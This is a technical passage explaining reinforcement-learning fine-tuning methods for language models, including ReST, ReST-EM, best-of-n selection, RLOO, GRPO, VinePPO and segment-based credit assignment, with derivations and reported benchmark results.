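*ReST* (reinforced self-training) runs several rounds of fine-tuning on one round of samples. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation. A "Grow" step samples translations from the policy. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the policy on the translations whose reward is above a threshold, which rises through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human translations stay in the training mixture to keep the policy from diverging.

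*ReST-EM*, introduced in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), adapts this method to tasks where a checker gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same answers, so ReST-EM drops the rising thresholds. It also leaves out the human-written answers and starts each round of fine-tuning from the original base model.

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) takes only one gradient step per round. It samples a small batch of answers, for example 16, keeps the best according to a reward model, takes the step and samples again. It also adds a KL penalty to the loss.

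| Method | Answers per prompt | Kept | Each round starts from | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Havrilla and colleagues) | 96 | All distinct right answers | Pretrained model | 2 to 4 rounds |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | The best one | Current policy | 10 to 18 rounds |
| ReST | Varies by dataset | All above a rising threshold | Current policy | 1 or 2 rounds of sampling, up to 5 of fine-tuning on each |
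| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Right answers, at most 10 | Base model | Up to 3 rounds |
| SuperHF | About 16 | The best one | Current policy | Many rounds of one step |

### Best-of-n or a threshold

Taking the best of $n$ answers to a prompt requires only ranking them, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter. This suits reward models, because a score of 2 on one prompt may not mean the same as a score of 2 on another. A single threshold for all prompts would keep many answers to prompts where scores happen to run high and none where they run low. The drawback of best-of-$n$ is that it keeps an answer even when all $n$ are bad. With a checker, this is easy to avoid by skipping any prompt for which all $n$ answers are wrong.

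A larger $n$ gives better training examples, but the returns diminish quickly. Dong and colleagues started from a policy with an average reward of 0.772 and reached 2.180 with $n=8$, 2.251 with $n=16$ and 2.329 with $n=32$.

Most of the gain in reward comes from filtering the samples. On a German-to-English translation set, Gulcehre and colleagues measured an average reward of 70.9 (out of 100) after ordinary supervised training. Adding the policy's own unfiltered translations to the training data raised it to 71.9, and four Improve steps with rising filter thresholds raised it to 77.8.

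Another selection rule samples exactly from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective from the first section. It draws an answer from the reference model and accepts it with probability $\exp((R-R_{\max})/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), a paper on image generators, restates this as a folklore result. With a reward model, the rule wastes most samples when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.05$, it accepts an answer that scores 0.2 below the maximum only 1.8% of the time, which is why practitioners accept a fixed share instead. With a checker that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the rule accepts every right answer and, at $\beta=0.1$, about one wrong answer in 22,000. Keeping only the answers that pass the checker is therefore almost exactly the theoretical rule, as long as the samples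 come from the reference model.

### Restarting or continuing

Fine-tuning the current policy in each round lets improvements accumulate, but overfitting and drift accumulate too. Restarting each round from the base model limits drift to what one fine-tuning run can produce, but the gains from earlier rounds are then passed on only through the kept answers.

When an automatic checker selects the samples, the evidence favours restarting each round from the base model over continuing from the last fine-tuned one. Singh and colleagues tried both on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model was substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data. Havrilla and colleagues also found restarting crucial for the best results. RAFT and ReST both continue from the last model. This makes more sense for them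 because a RAFT round uses only a small batch of prompts and a ReST Improve step uses a shrinking set of data, so a base model fine-tuned on either would lose most of the gains from earlier rounds. Gulcehre and colleagues lower the learning rate at each ReST Improve step to slow overfitting.

### Few large rounds or many small ones

Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating rounds improves results or whether only the total number of samples matters. They sampled three times as many answers from the base model as in a normal round and fine-tuned once. This gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. The rounds helped by less than two points, and these appear to be single runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attributed to variance, so the difference between one round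 and three may not be much larger than the noise.

In theory, rounds matter more when $n$ is modest and the policy fits the selected answers well. If a policy matches a best-of-$m$ sampler, the best of $n$ of its answers is equivalent to the best of $nm$ answers from the original policy. Three perfectly fitted rounds at $n=16$ would thus imitate the best of 4,096, using 48 samples per prompt. Real rounds fall far short of this. In the RAFT run with $n=32$ and a temperature of 1, the best of 32 answers from the starting policy averaged a reward of 3.43, but the trained policy reached only 2.294 by the end of the run.

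### Temperature

Dividing the policy's logits by a *temperature* during sampling can sharpen or flatten its distribution. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and Havrilla and colleagues used 1.0.

Sampling at a low temperature produces fewer blunders per sample, but the policy then trains on samples from a sharpened distribution. If the policy picks one of two options 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks that option 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. A policy that fits these samples perfectly will then pick it 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. After three such rounds the figure is 98%, even if no reward is used.

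Dong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. With $n=8$, temperatures of 0.7, 0.85 and 1.0 gave nearly equal final rewards of 2.198, 2.180 and 2.143. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a crude measure of variety, started at 0.250 and ended at 0.230, 0.237 and 0.263 respectively. Raising $n$ to 32 at a temperature of 1.0 more than made up for the lost reward. They recommend combining a larger $n$ with the highest temperature at which the starting policy still writes sensible text. Reading a sample of the answers kept in the first round is enough to find that temperature.

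### Which objective the update follows

Imitating one's own successes looks like a heuristic, but with a 0-or-1 reward it has an exact meaning. Let $p$ be the pass rate on one prompt, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over all right answers. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{right}\big]$$

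The fraction in the middle is the probability of drawing $y$ when we throw away wrong answers and draw again. So the average fine-tuning gradient over the right answers to a prompt is the gradient of $\log p$. Reinforcement learning on the same reward follows the gradient of $p$ itself. Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and treat several popular methods as ascent on different increasing functions of $p$.

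For a single prompt, the gradients of $p$ and $\log p$ point in the same direction, but the gradient of $\log p$ is larger by a factor of $1/p$. Across many prompts, this factor gives more weight to those with low $p$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% on one prompt improves the $\log p$ objective as much as raising it from 50% to 100% on another, but improves the $p$ objective only a fiftieth as much.

With a finite number of samples the factor is smaller. If we average over the right answers among $n$ samples and skip the prompt when there are none, the expected weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is

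$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

With one sample this weight is 1, which gives plain reinforcement learning. With many samples it approaches $1/p$, but never exceeds $n$. At $n=32$ a prompt with $p=0.01$ gets a weight of about 27 instead of 100, because 72% of the time no sample is right. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a method on this fact.

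All of this assumes that each prompt's right answers are averaged, so that each solved prompt counts once. Pooling every right answer into one training set changes what the training maximises. At 100 samples each, a prompt with $p=0.9$ contributes 90 examples and a prompt with $p=0.1$ contributes 10. The count is proportional to $p$, which cancels the factor of $1/p$ and brings back the gradient of $p$, with its weighting towards easy prompts. Keeping one right answer per solved prompt restores the averaged weighting. ReST-EM draws 32 samples per prompt and keeps at most 10 right answers, which gives a weighting between the two. Prompts with a pass rate above about 0.3 count roughly equally, while below that the number of examples shrinks in proportion to $p$.

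Researchers disagree about whether maximising $\log p$ is better than maximising $p$. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of $p$ to $p$ itself, since a sufficiently flexible policy maximises all of them by always answering correctly. They liken this to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that $\log p$ is what supervised learning would maximise if it could differentiate through the sampling, and it reports better results than GRPO on every task and model tested. The two positions are compatible because real policies never reach the point where all the objectives agree, and before that point the weight on hard prompts can matter a lot.

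### When the samples go stale

The identity holds when the samples come from the policy being updated. This is true for the first gradient step after sampling, if the temperature is 1 and training continues from the policy that produced the samples. From the second step on, the kept answers come from an earlier version of the policy. SuperHF takes one step per round, so its samples always come from the current policy. After its first round, ReST-EM never exactly meets the condition, because it fits the base model to answers from a later policy.

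With stale samples, the loss pulls the policy towards a fixed target, which is the distribution of right answers under the policy that generated the samples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives this for samples from a fixed base model. Fine-tuning then minimises the KL divergence from the base model, filtered to right answers, to the policy. This penalises the policy for giving low probability to any right answer the base model can produce. PPO would correct for the mismatch between the sampling policy and the current one with its probability ratio. Iterative fine-tuning makes no correction, so the target changes only with the next round of sampling.

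Singh and colleagues justify the procedure differently, as expectation-maximisation, a classical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and fitting parameters. Sampling and filtering correspond to the first step, and fine-tuning to the second. Each step raises a lower bound on the log-probability of success, so the method is still justified when it trains on samples from an earlier version of the model. But the guarantee applies to the training prompts and assumes that both steps are carried out exactly, whereas a real round has a few dozen samples per prompt.

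Tolerance of stale data is useful because it lets the kept answers come from another model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller PaLM 2 model, from Google's 2023 family, on the larger one's solutions, and it did better than when fine-tuned on its own solutions. Similarly, Dong and colleagues trained the small GPT-Neo-2.7B on answers from the stronger LLaMA-7B, and it reached a final reward of 0.739, compared with 0.210 when trained on its own answers.

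### Credit within an answer

Fine-tuning on a right answer gives every token in it a weight of 1, and a wrong answer gets no weight at all.

In the three-step example, selection still makes the key substitution more common. Suppose the policy finds it in 40 of 100 answers. The value after this step is 0.9, so 36 of these 40 answers are correct. The overall pass rate is 0.4, so 4 of the other 60 answers must also be correct. The filter keeps the 40 correct answers, 36 of which contain the substitution, so its frequency rises from 40% in the sampled answers to 90% in the training data. The opening restatement of the problem appears in every answer, so its frequency does not change.

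On fresh samples, discarding the 60 failures doesn't bias the update. Giving them a negative weight would act as a baseline and usually reduce the noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does this by subtracting the average gradient over all samples, correct and incorrect. Without a baseline, the weight on incidental wording averages out only over many kept answers. Most recipes keep few answers per prompt and train on them more than once, so the policy learns some of the incidental wording.

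If a kept answer reaches the right result through faulty reasoning, the policy trains on the wrong steps too. STaR, a 2022 relative of expert iteration, showed the model the correct result for problems it had failed and asked it to derive that result. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that showing the model the result greatly increased the number of solutions that were correct only in their result and not in their reasoning.

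### How far best-of-n moves the policy

A recipe without a KL penalty still needs some idea of how far each round can move the policy. For best-of-$n$ selection there is a formula. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to be the best of $n$, the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower, and any of the $n$ samples could be the winner. If there are no ties, selection therefore multiplies the probability of $y$ by $nF(y)^{n-1}$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states this density. Since $F$ is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the reference model is

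$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$. The value grows slowly, since quadrupling the number of samples adds at most about 1.4 nats.

The formula is exact only when no two samples can tie, which requires a continuous range of answers. Many papers have treated it as an equality for language models, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$ and all scores differ, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This is negligible for a paragraph of text. With $\delta$ at one in a million and $n=16$, the error is below 0.0005.

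The formula can overestimate the divergence when answers are short or a checker gives the reward. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward is higher for 1. Selection can at most make the output always 1, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. With a checker, all correct answers get the same reward. At a pass rate of 0.4 and $n=16$, picking a correct answer at random gives a divergence of 0.91 nats, about half the formula's value.

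The formula describes the selected answers, which are the target of one round. A policy that imitates them imperfectly moves less in the intended direction and may also move in others, and each round's target builds on the last, so the formula can't replace measuring the trained policy's divergence. To limit that divergence, RAFT can subtract $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's reward before ranking. In Dong and colleagues' runs, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029 and kept the policy closer to its start, with little effect on fluency or variety. SuperHF puts its penalty in the loss and measures the divergence in the opposite direction to PPO's, which penalizes the policy for making text the starting model would have written less likely.

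### Using the rejected answers

*Best-of-n distillation* trains a policy to write in one attempt what best-of-$n$ selection would have picked. The simplest form fine-tunes on the selected answers, and Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example. With $n=16$, this discards fifteen scored answers for each one it keeps. More elaborate forms use the density above to set targets for the rejected answers too. An answer that beats 12 of the 15 others has an $F$ of about 0.8, so its probability should change by a factor of $16\times0.8^{15}$, or about 0.56. The selected answer's probability should rise up to sixteenfold, and a middling answer's should fall almost to zero. These targets are approximate, since sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of $F$.

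Best-of-$n$ multiplies the base policy's density by $nF^{n-1}$, which is the same as multiplying it by $\exp((n-1)\log F)$ and rescaling. The resulting policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\log F$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Best-of-$n$ therefore behaves like reinforcement learning on an answer's rank. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* reaches the same conclusion for a wider family of selection rules.

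*Iterative DPO* uses pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. It comes from solving the closed-form optimum for the reward: $R$ equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels between two answers to the same prompt. In the iterative version, each round samples new answers from the current policy, pairs the best with the worst (or a right one with a wrong one), trains on the pairs and repeats.

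Pairing a right answer with a wrong one improves credit assignment when both open with the same words. The shared tokens contribute equally to both terms of the loss and cancel, so the update depends only on the tokens after the answers diverge. In practice, two sampled answers seldom share more than a short opening. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the terms, training can reduce it while the probability of both answers falls, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong give no pairs.

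*ReST-RL* (2025) uses filtering to select promising partial answers as starting points. It then samples new endings and trains the model on them with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On coding benchmarks, it outperformed a version of ReST trained with DPO.

### Signs that a run is going wrong

Accuracy on the training prompts is a poor guide to performance on new problems, because a policy can score perfectly by reproducing solutions it has trained on. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy on MATH, which has 7,500 training problems, improved little after the first. On the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 problems, test accuracy fell in the second round, as did performance on HumanEval. The researchers suspect overfitting to the small APPS problem set. The usual remedies are to cap the number of answers per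 prompt, restart from the base model, and use a validation set to decide when to stop.

Falling diversity is harder to notice because the average score can keep rising. A correct but unusual solution that makes up 1% of the policy's answers is missing from a batch of 32 samples 72% of the time. The policy then trains only on the more common solutions, and the next round is likely to sample the rare one even less. A useful check is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If accuracy with one answer rises while pass@k at a large $k$ falls, the policy is concentrating on fewer solutions, and later rounds will have less to select from. This did not happen to Singh and colleagues' larger model, which beat its base model at every $k$ they measured, typically by the widest margin at $k=1$. Its solutions also remained varied enough for a majority vote over 64 of them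 to raise MATH accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 44.0% for the base model's vote.

Gains often stop after a few rounds even when nothing has gone wrong. Havrilla and colleagues' models levelled off after two rounds when an already fine-tuned model supplied the first answers, and after four when a pretrained one did. By then, most prompts that the policy can solve produce more of what it already writes, and the unsolved prompts add no training data. Another round of the same kind will not change this, but sampling more answers per unsolved prompt (a larger $n$) or adding new prompts of middling difficulty might.

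When the score comes from a reward model, it can rise even as human raters come to like the outputs less. Gulcehre and colleagues found that a second round of sampling raised the reward further, but human raters preferred the translations from policies that had gone through only one round. They suggest collecting new human judgements on the latest policy's outputs and updating the reward model between rounds.

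## Estimating values by sampling instead of with a critic

Monte-Carlo methods replace PPO's critic with averages of sampled rewards. Starting every sample at the prompt takes modest compute but gives only one value per prompt. To estimate values at points within an answer, samples must start from each of those points, which requires far more sampling.

### One baseline per prompt

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) both estimate the value at the prompt only. REINFORCE is the original name of the plain policy gradient. Both methods sample a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and compute one advantage for each answer:

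$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar R$, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$.

Suppose a checker marks two of five answers right. In RLOO, each right answer has one other right answer among the remaining four, so its baseline is 0.25 and its advantage is +0.75. Each wrong answer has two right answers among the remaining four, so its baseline is 0.5 and its advantage is −0.5. The group's mean reward is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.49.

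| Calculation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| GRPO (the same, divided by 0.49) | +1.22 | −0.82 |

A baseline must not depend on the answer it is compared with, but the group mean includes that answer's own reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this biases GRPO's gradient, while RLOO's stays unbiased. The bias from the mean is harmless because it only scales the gradient by the same factor for every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that. RLOO's advantages are exactly $G/(G-1)$ times the mean-centred ones, or 5/4 in this example. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) likewise derives that subtracting the group mean makes the average update $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the pass rate.

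*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares RLOO's baseline with an older one, the average of all rewards seen so far in training. This average needs only one answer per prompt but ignores how hard the prompt is. If the average is 0.4, a right answer to a prompt the policy nearly always solves still gets an advantage of +0.6. RLOO gives that answer an advantage close to zero, because the other answers in its group are right too.

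### What dividing by the standard deviation does

When rewards are 0 or 1, the two ways of centring and scaling differ only in how strongly they push. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the right answers in a group, and $g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Averaging over the group gives

$$\text{mean-centred update}=\sigma^2\,(g_+-g_-),\qquad \text{GRPO update}=\sigma\,(g_+-g_-)$$

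This leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Both updates move the policy towards its right answers and away from its wrong ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the identity for $\sigma$ to compare several popular variants. For a group of eight, the strengths are:

| Right answers out of 8 | Without the division ($\sigma^2$) | With the division ($\sigma$) |
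|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The division raises a prompt with one right answer from 44% to 66% of the strength of a prompt with four. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain influence relative to prompts of medium difficulty.

The effect grows with the size of the group. For groups with a single right answer, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold at $G=8$ and up to tenfold when $G$ is between 64 and 128.

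A larger update can be useful on a hard prompt because right answers are rare. It is harder to justify on an easy prompt, where a single wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of −0.875, even though the policy has little left to learn. Qi and colleagues found the same problem when PPO normalises advantages across a batch.

The division also changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht show that GRPO with large groups follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, instead of the gradient of $p$. The weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is then

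$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which equals 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at both $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$. The $\log p$ objective of iterative fine-tuning gives extra weight only to hard prompts, since its factor of $1/p$ is close to 1 when $p$ is 0.99. Implementations usually add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves GRPO's objective back towards $p$. Davis and Recht say they don't know why the arcsine would be a good choice.

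Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also removes a bias that penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer gets half the penalty of each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. Neither change helps when all rewards in a group are identical, because every advantage is then zero.

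### Why every token gets the same credit

The answers in a group start from the same prompt but usually diverge within a few words, so their average reward estimates the value only at the prompt. RLOO and GRPO therefore give every token of an answer the same advantage.

Ahmadian and colleagues defend this simplification. They treat the whole answer as one action and see no need to model partial answers, because human preferences apply to complete ones. They also argue that noisy gradients are less of a problem for a language model than for a system that learns from scratch, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

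To test the argument about noise, they trained Llama-7B with PPO at several values of $\lambda$ on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference data. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell as $\lambda$ decreased, so bootstrapping did more harm by adding bias than good by reducing noise. This is evidence against relying on a critic's intermediate predictions, but not against finer credit assignment in general, because accurate values for partial answers would reduce noise without adding bias.

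### VinePPO: sampling from inside the answer

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues designed to test whether better credit assignment helps, estimates values at several points in each answer. It leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. For each training answer, the program does the following:

1. Split the answer into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, give the policy the prompt and the partial answer, and sample $K$ continuations.
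3. Score the continuations and average their rewards to estimate the value at that point.
4. Subtract the value before each step from the value after it. For the last step, use the answer's actual reward as the value after it.
5. Give every token in a step that step's advantage and run the usual clipped update.

In the three-step example, where the true values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the steps have true advantages of 0, 0.5 and 0.1. With nine continuations from each point, a typical result might be four, three and eight right answers, which would give value estimates of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.89 and advantages of −0.11, 0.56 and 0.11. The key step still has the largest advantage, but the harmless restatement gets a small penalty by chance.

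Kazemnejad and colleagues split answers into steps by simple rules. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line was a step. For MATH, they split at line breaks and punctuation but not inside formulas, and further divided any step longer than 100 characters, for example at an equals sign. They used the continuations only to estimate values, because training on them would require value estimates inside each continuation.

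VinePPO has to be able to resume from any partial answer, because the average reward of the $K$ continuations measures the value of a state only if they all start from exactly that state. For a model that only writes text, feeding the partial answer back in is enough. The name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, which used the same idea in 2015 but was limited to environments that can return to an intermediate state. Most standard reinforcement-learning environments can only restart from the beginning.

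### Noise and the number of continuations

Each continuation is right with probability $V$, the true value at its starting point, so the standard deviation of an average over $K$ continuations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

With $V=0.5$ and $K=9$ continuations, a value estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17. An advantage is the difference between two independent estimates, so its standard deviation is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or 0.24. An advantage of 0.5 is about twice the noise, while an advantage of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from it. Halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. The noise is also smaller when the outcome is nearly settled. At $V=0.95$, the standard deviation of a value estimate is 0.07 with the same number of continuations.

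Noisy estimates can still be better than giving every step the same credit. If a step has no effect and the prompt's pass rate is 0.5, RLOO with a perfect baseline gives the step either +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the answer passes. VinePPO's estimate for the same step has a standard deviation of 0.71 at $K=1$, which is worse than RLOO's 0.5, but it matches RLOO at $K=2$ and falls to 0.24 at $K=9$. The policy gradient stays unbiased at any $K$ because the errors average out over many answers.

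Estimating values this way requires generating a lot of text. An answer with ten steps has ten starting points, counting the prompt, so $K=9$ requires 90 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter. If the steps are equally long and the continuations end at about the same place as the original answer, the 90 continuations contain about as many tokens as 50 full answers. The program doesn't compute gradients on the continuations, and software built for fast generation makes producing them feasible. On eight H100 GPUs, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model.

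### The VinePPO experiment

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two open models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and MATH separately. They first fine-tuned each model on the example solutions in the training set, and every method started from that fine-tuned model. The comparison included PPO, RLOO, GRPO, ReST-EM and DPO-Positive, a version of DPO that adds a penalty when the probability of the right answer falls.

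Each method used the same number of training answers. Eight answers were sampled per question on each of eight passes through the data, for a total of 64 for each question. This total excludes VinePPO's additional continuations, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

The researchers tuned PPO on the smaller model, trying different batch sizes, KL coefficients, sampling temperatures and values of $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1, of which 1 worked best. They reused all of PPO's settings for VinePPO without further tuning, which favours PPO. For RLOO and GRPO, they retuned the KL coefficient. PPO lacked the later repairs described in the section on critics, such as a bounded output, so the experiment compares sampling with a well-tuned ordinary critic.

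VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. Its training steps took longer. On MATH, they averaged 380 seconds with RhoMath and 583 with DeepSeekMath, compared with 80 and 312 for PPO. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model, trained on MATH | Time per step compared with PPO | Reduction in steps to PPO's peak | Reduction in wall-clock time to PPO's peak |
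|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | About 5x | 9x | 3.0x |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | About 2x | 2.8x | 1.51x |

Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 on the smaller model improved accuracy each time. It also shortened total training time, because the better updates more than made up for the slower steps.

VinePPO also worked better than PPO with more varied samples. In runs with DeepSeekMath on MATH that covered the first third of training, VinePPO learned faster at sampling temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0 than at 0.6, while PPO gained nothing from higher temperatures and diverged at 1.0. At higher temperatures, PPO's critic has to generalise to a wider range of partial answers. VinePPO avoids this problem because it estimates the value of each partial answer by sampling continuations from it. VinePPO also reached higher accuracy at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. One likely reason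 is that its loss omits steps with an estimated advantage of zero, so it doesn't adjust the policy on tokens that made no difference.

ReST-EM overfitted near the end of training, and it gained less test accuracy than any other method for the same gain in training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried more samples per question and fewer right answers per question, without much improvement. They attribute the overfitting to the lack of credit assignment, but this can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO and GRPO also give all tokens the same credit. Unlike them, ReST-EM discards wrong answers, and in this experiment it trained for eight passes on each round's samples.

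### How accurate was the critic?

PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, so Kazemnejad and colleagues checked those directly. They sampled 256 continuations from each step and used the average reward, which has a standard deviation of at most 0.03, as a reference value. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the reference. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were accurate 70–90% of the time throughout training. The critic often gave high values to steps from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to steps from which it almost always succeeded.

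They then sampled five possible next steps from the same partial answer and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the best one. Random guessing would pick the best step 20% of the time. The critic stayed near this level for most of training and improved only slightly, while VinePPO identified the best step with high accuracy.

The usual training charts didn't show this failure. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score that high by distinguishing hard prompts from easy ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same answer. This would fit the value flattening that Li and colleagues later found.

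The critic's predictions also became less accurate in later steps of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble partial answers from the training data and later ones vary more. VinePPO's estimates became more accurate, since the outcome is more predictable in later steps and the same number of continuations gives less noise.

Two examples show what the estimated advantages capture. In one problem, the policy had to find $g(4)$ from the values of $f(x)$ and $g(f(x))$, which requires finding the $x$ where $f(x)=4$. The policy set out to calculate $f(4)$ instead, and that step got an advantage of −0.6. In another problem, two routine lines of fraction arithmetic got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. A value estimate that was too low by chance at the boundary between the two lines would produce this pattern.

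These results come from models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, tested on school and competition mathematics with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Answer length is the most serious of these limits. If steps stay the same size, an answer twice as long has twice as many starting points, and each continuation is about twice as long, so the number of extra tokens grows with the square of the answer's length. For each 100-step answer it trains on, VinePPO with $K=9$ would generate about as many extra tokens as 450 full answers contain.

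### Fewer starting points and sampling trees

One way to use fewer samples is to estimate values at fewer points. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places these points where the policy is uncertain. If the policy gives nearly every token in a passage a probability close to 1, the values before and after the passage will be almost equal, and estimating both wastes samples. SPO-chain, the paper's method for short answers, starts a new segment after every five low-probability tokens, meaning tokens to which the policy gave a probability below a threshold. It samples nine continuations at each boundary, as VinePPO does, and gives each segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens in that segment.

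With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and took less time to generate samples. Segments of two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than segments of five, but segments of 100 worked much worse, so a moderate number of boundaries gives most of the benefit.

Much of the gain over GRPO has little to do with value estimates. When Guo and colleagues restricted GRPO's updates to low-probability tokens, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, leaving about three points of the gain attributable to segment-level credit. Restricting the updates requires no extra sampling, so it is an attractive change to try before sampling continuations.

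For long answers, Guo and colleagues thought VinePPO needed too much computation to include in their experiments and used a sampling tree called SPO-tree instead. It samples six openings of a fixed length, extends each in six ways, and completes each of the 36 partial answers in six ways, giving 216 complete answers. A segment's value is the average value of the branches that follow it. Its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings, the segments that continue from the same point.

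The tree makes better use of its samples because the answers that provide the value estimates also serve as training examples. Early segments get the most reliable estimates, which is useful because the outcome is least certain there. An opening's value averages the rewards of 36 answers, and a middle segment's averages six. But training on 216 answers to one prompt can make the policy overfit to it, so Guo and colleagues spread each tree's samples over several updates.

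The table compares the accuracy of SPO-tree and GRPO, in percent, on 500 MATH problems. Both were used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000.

| Token limit at test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

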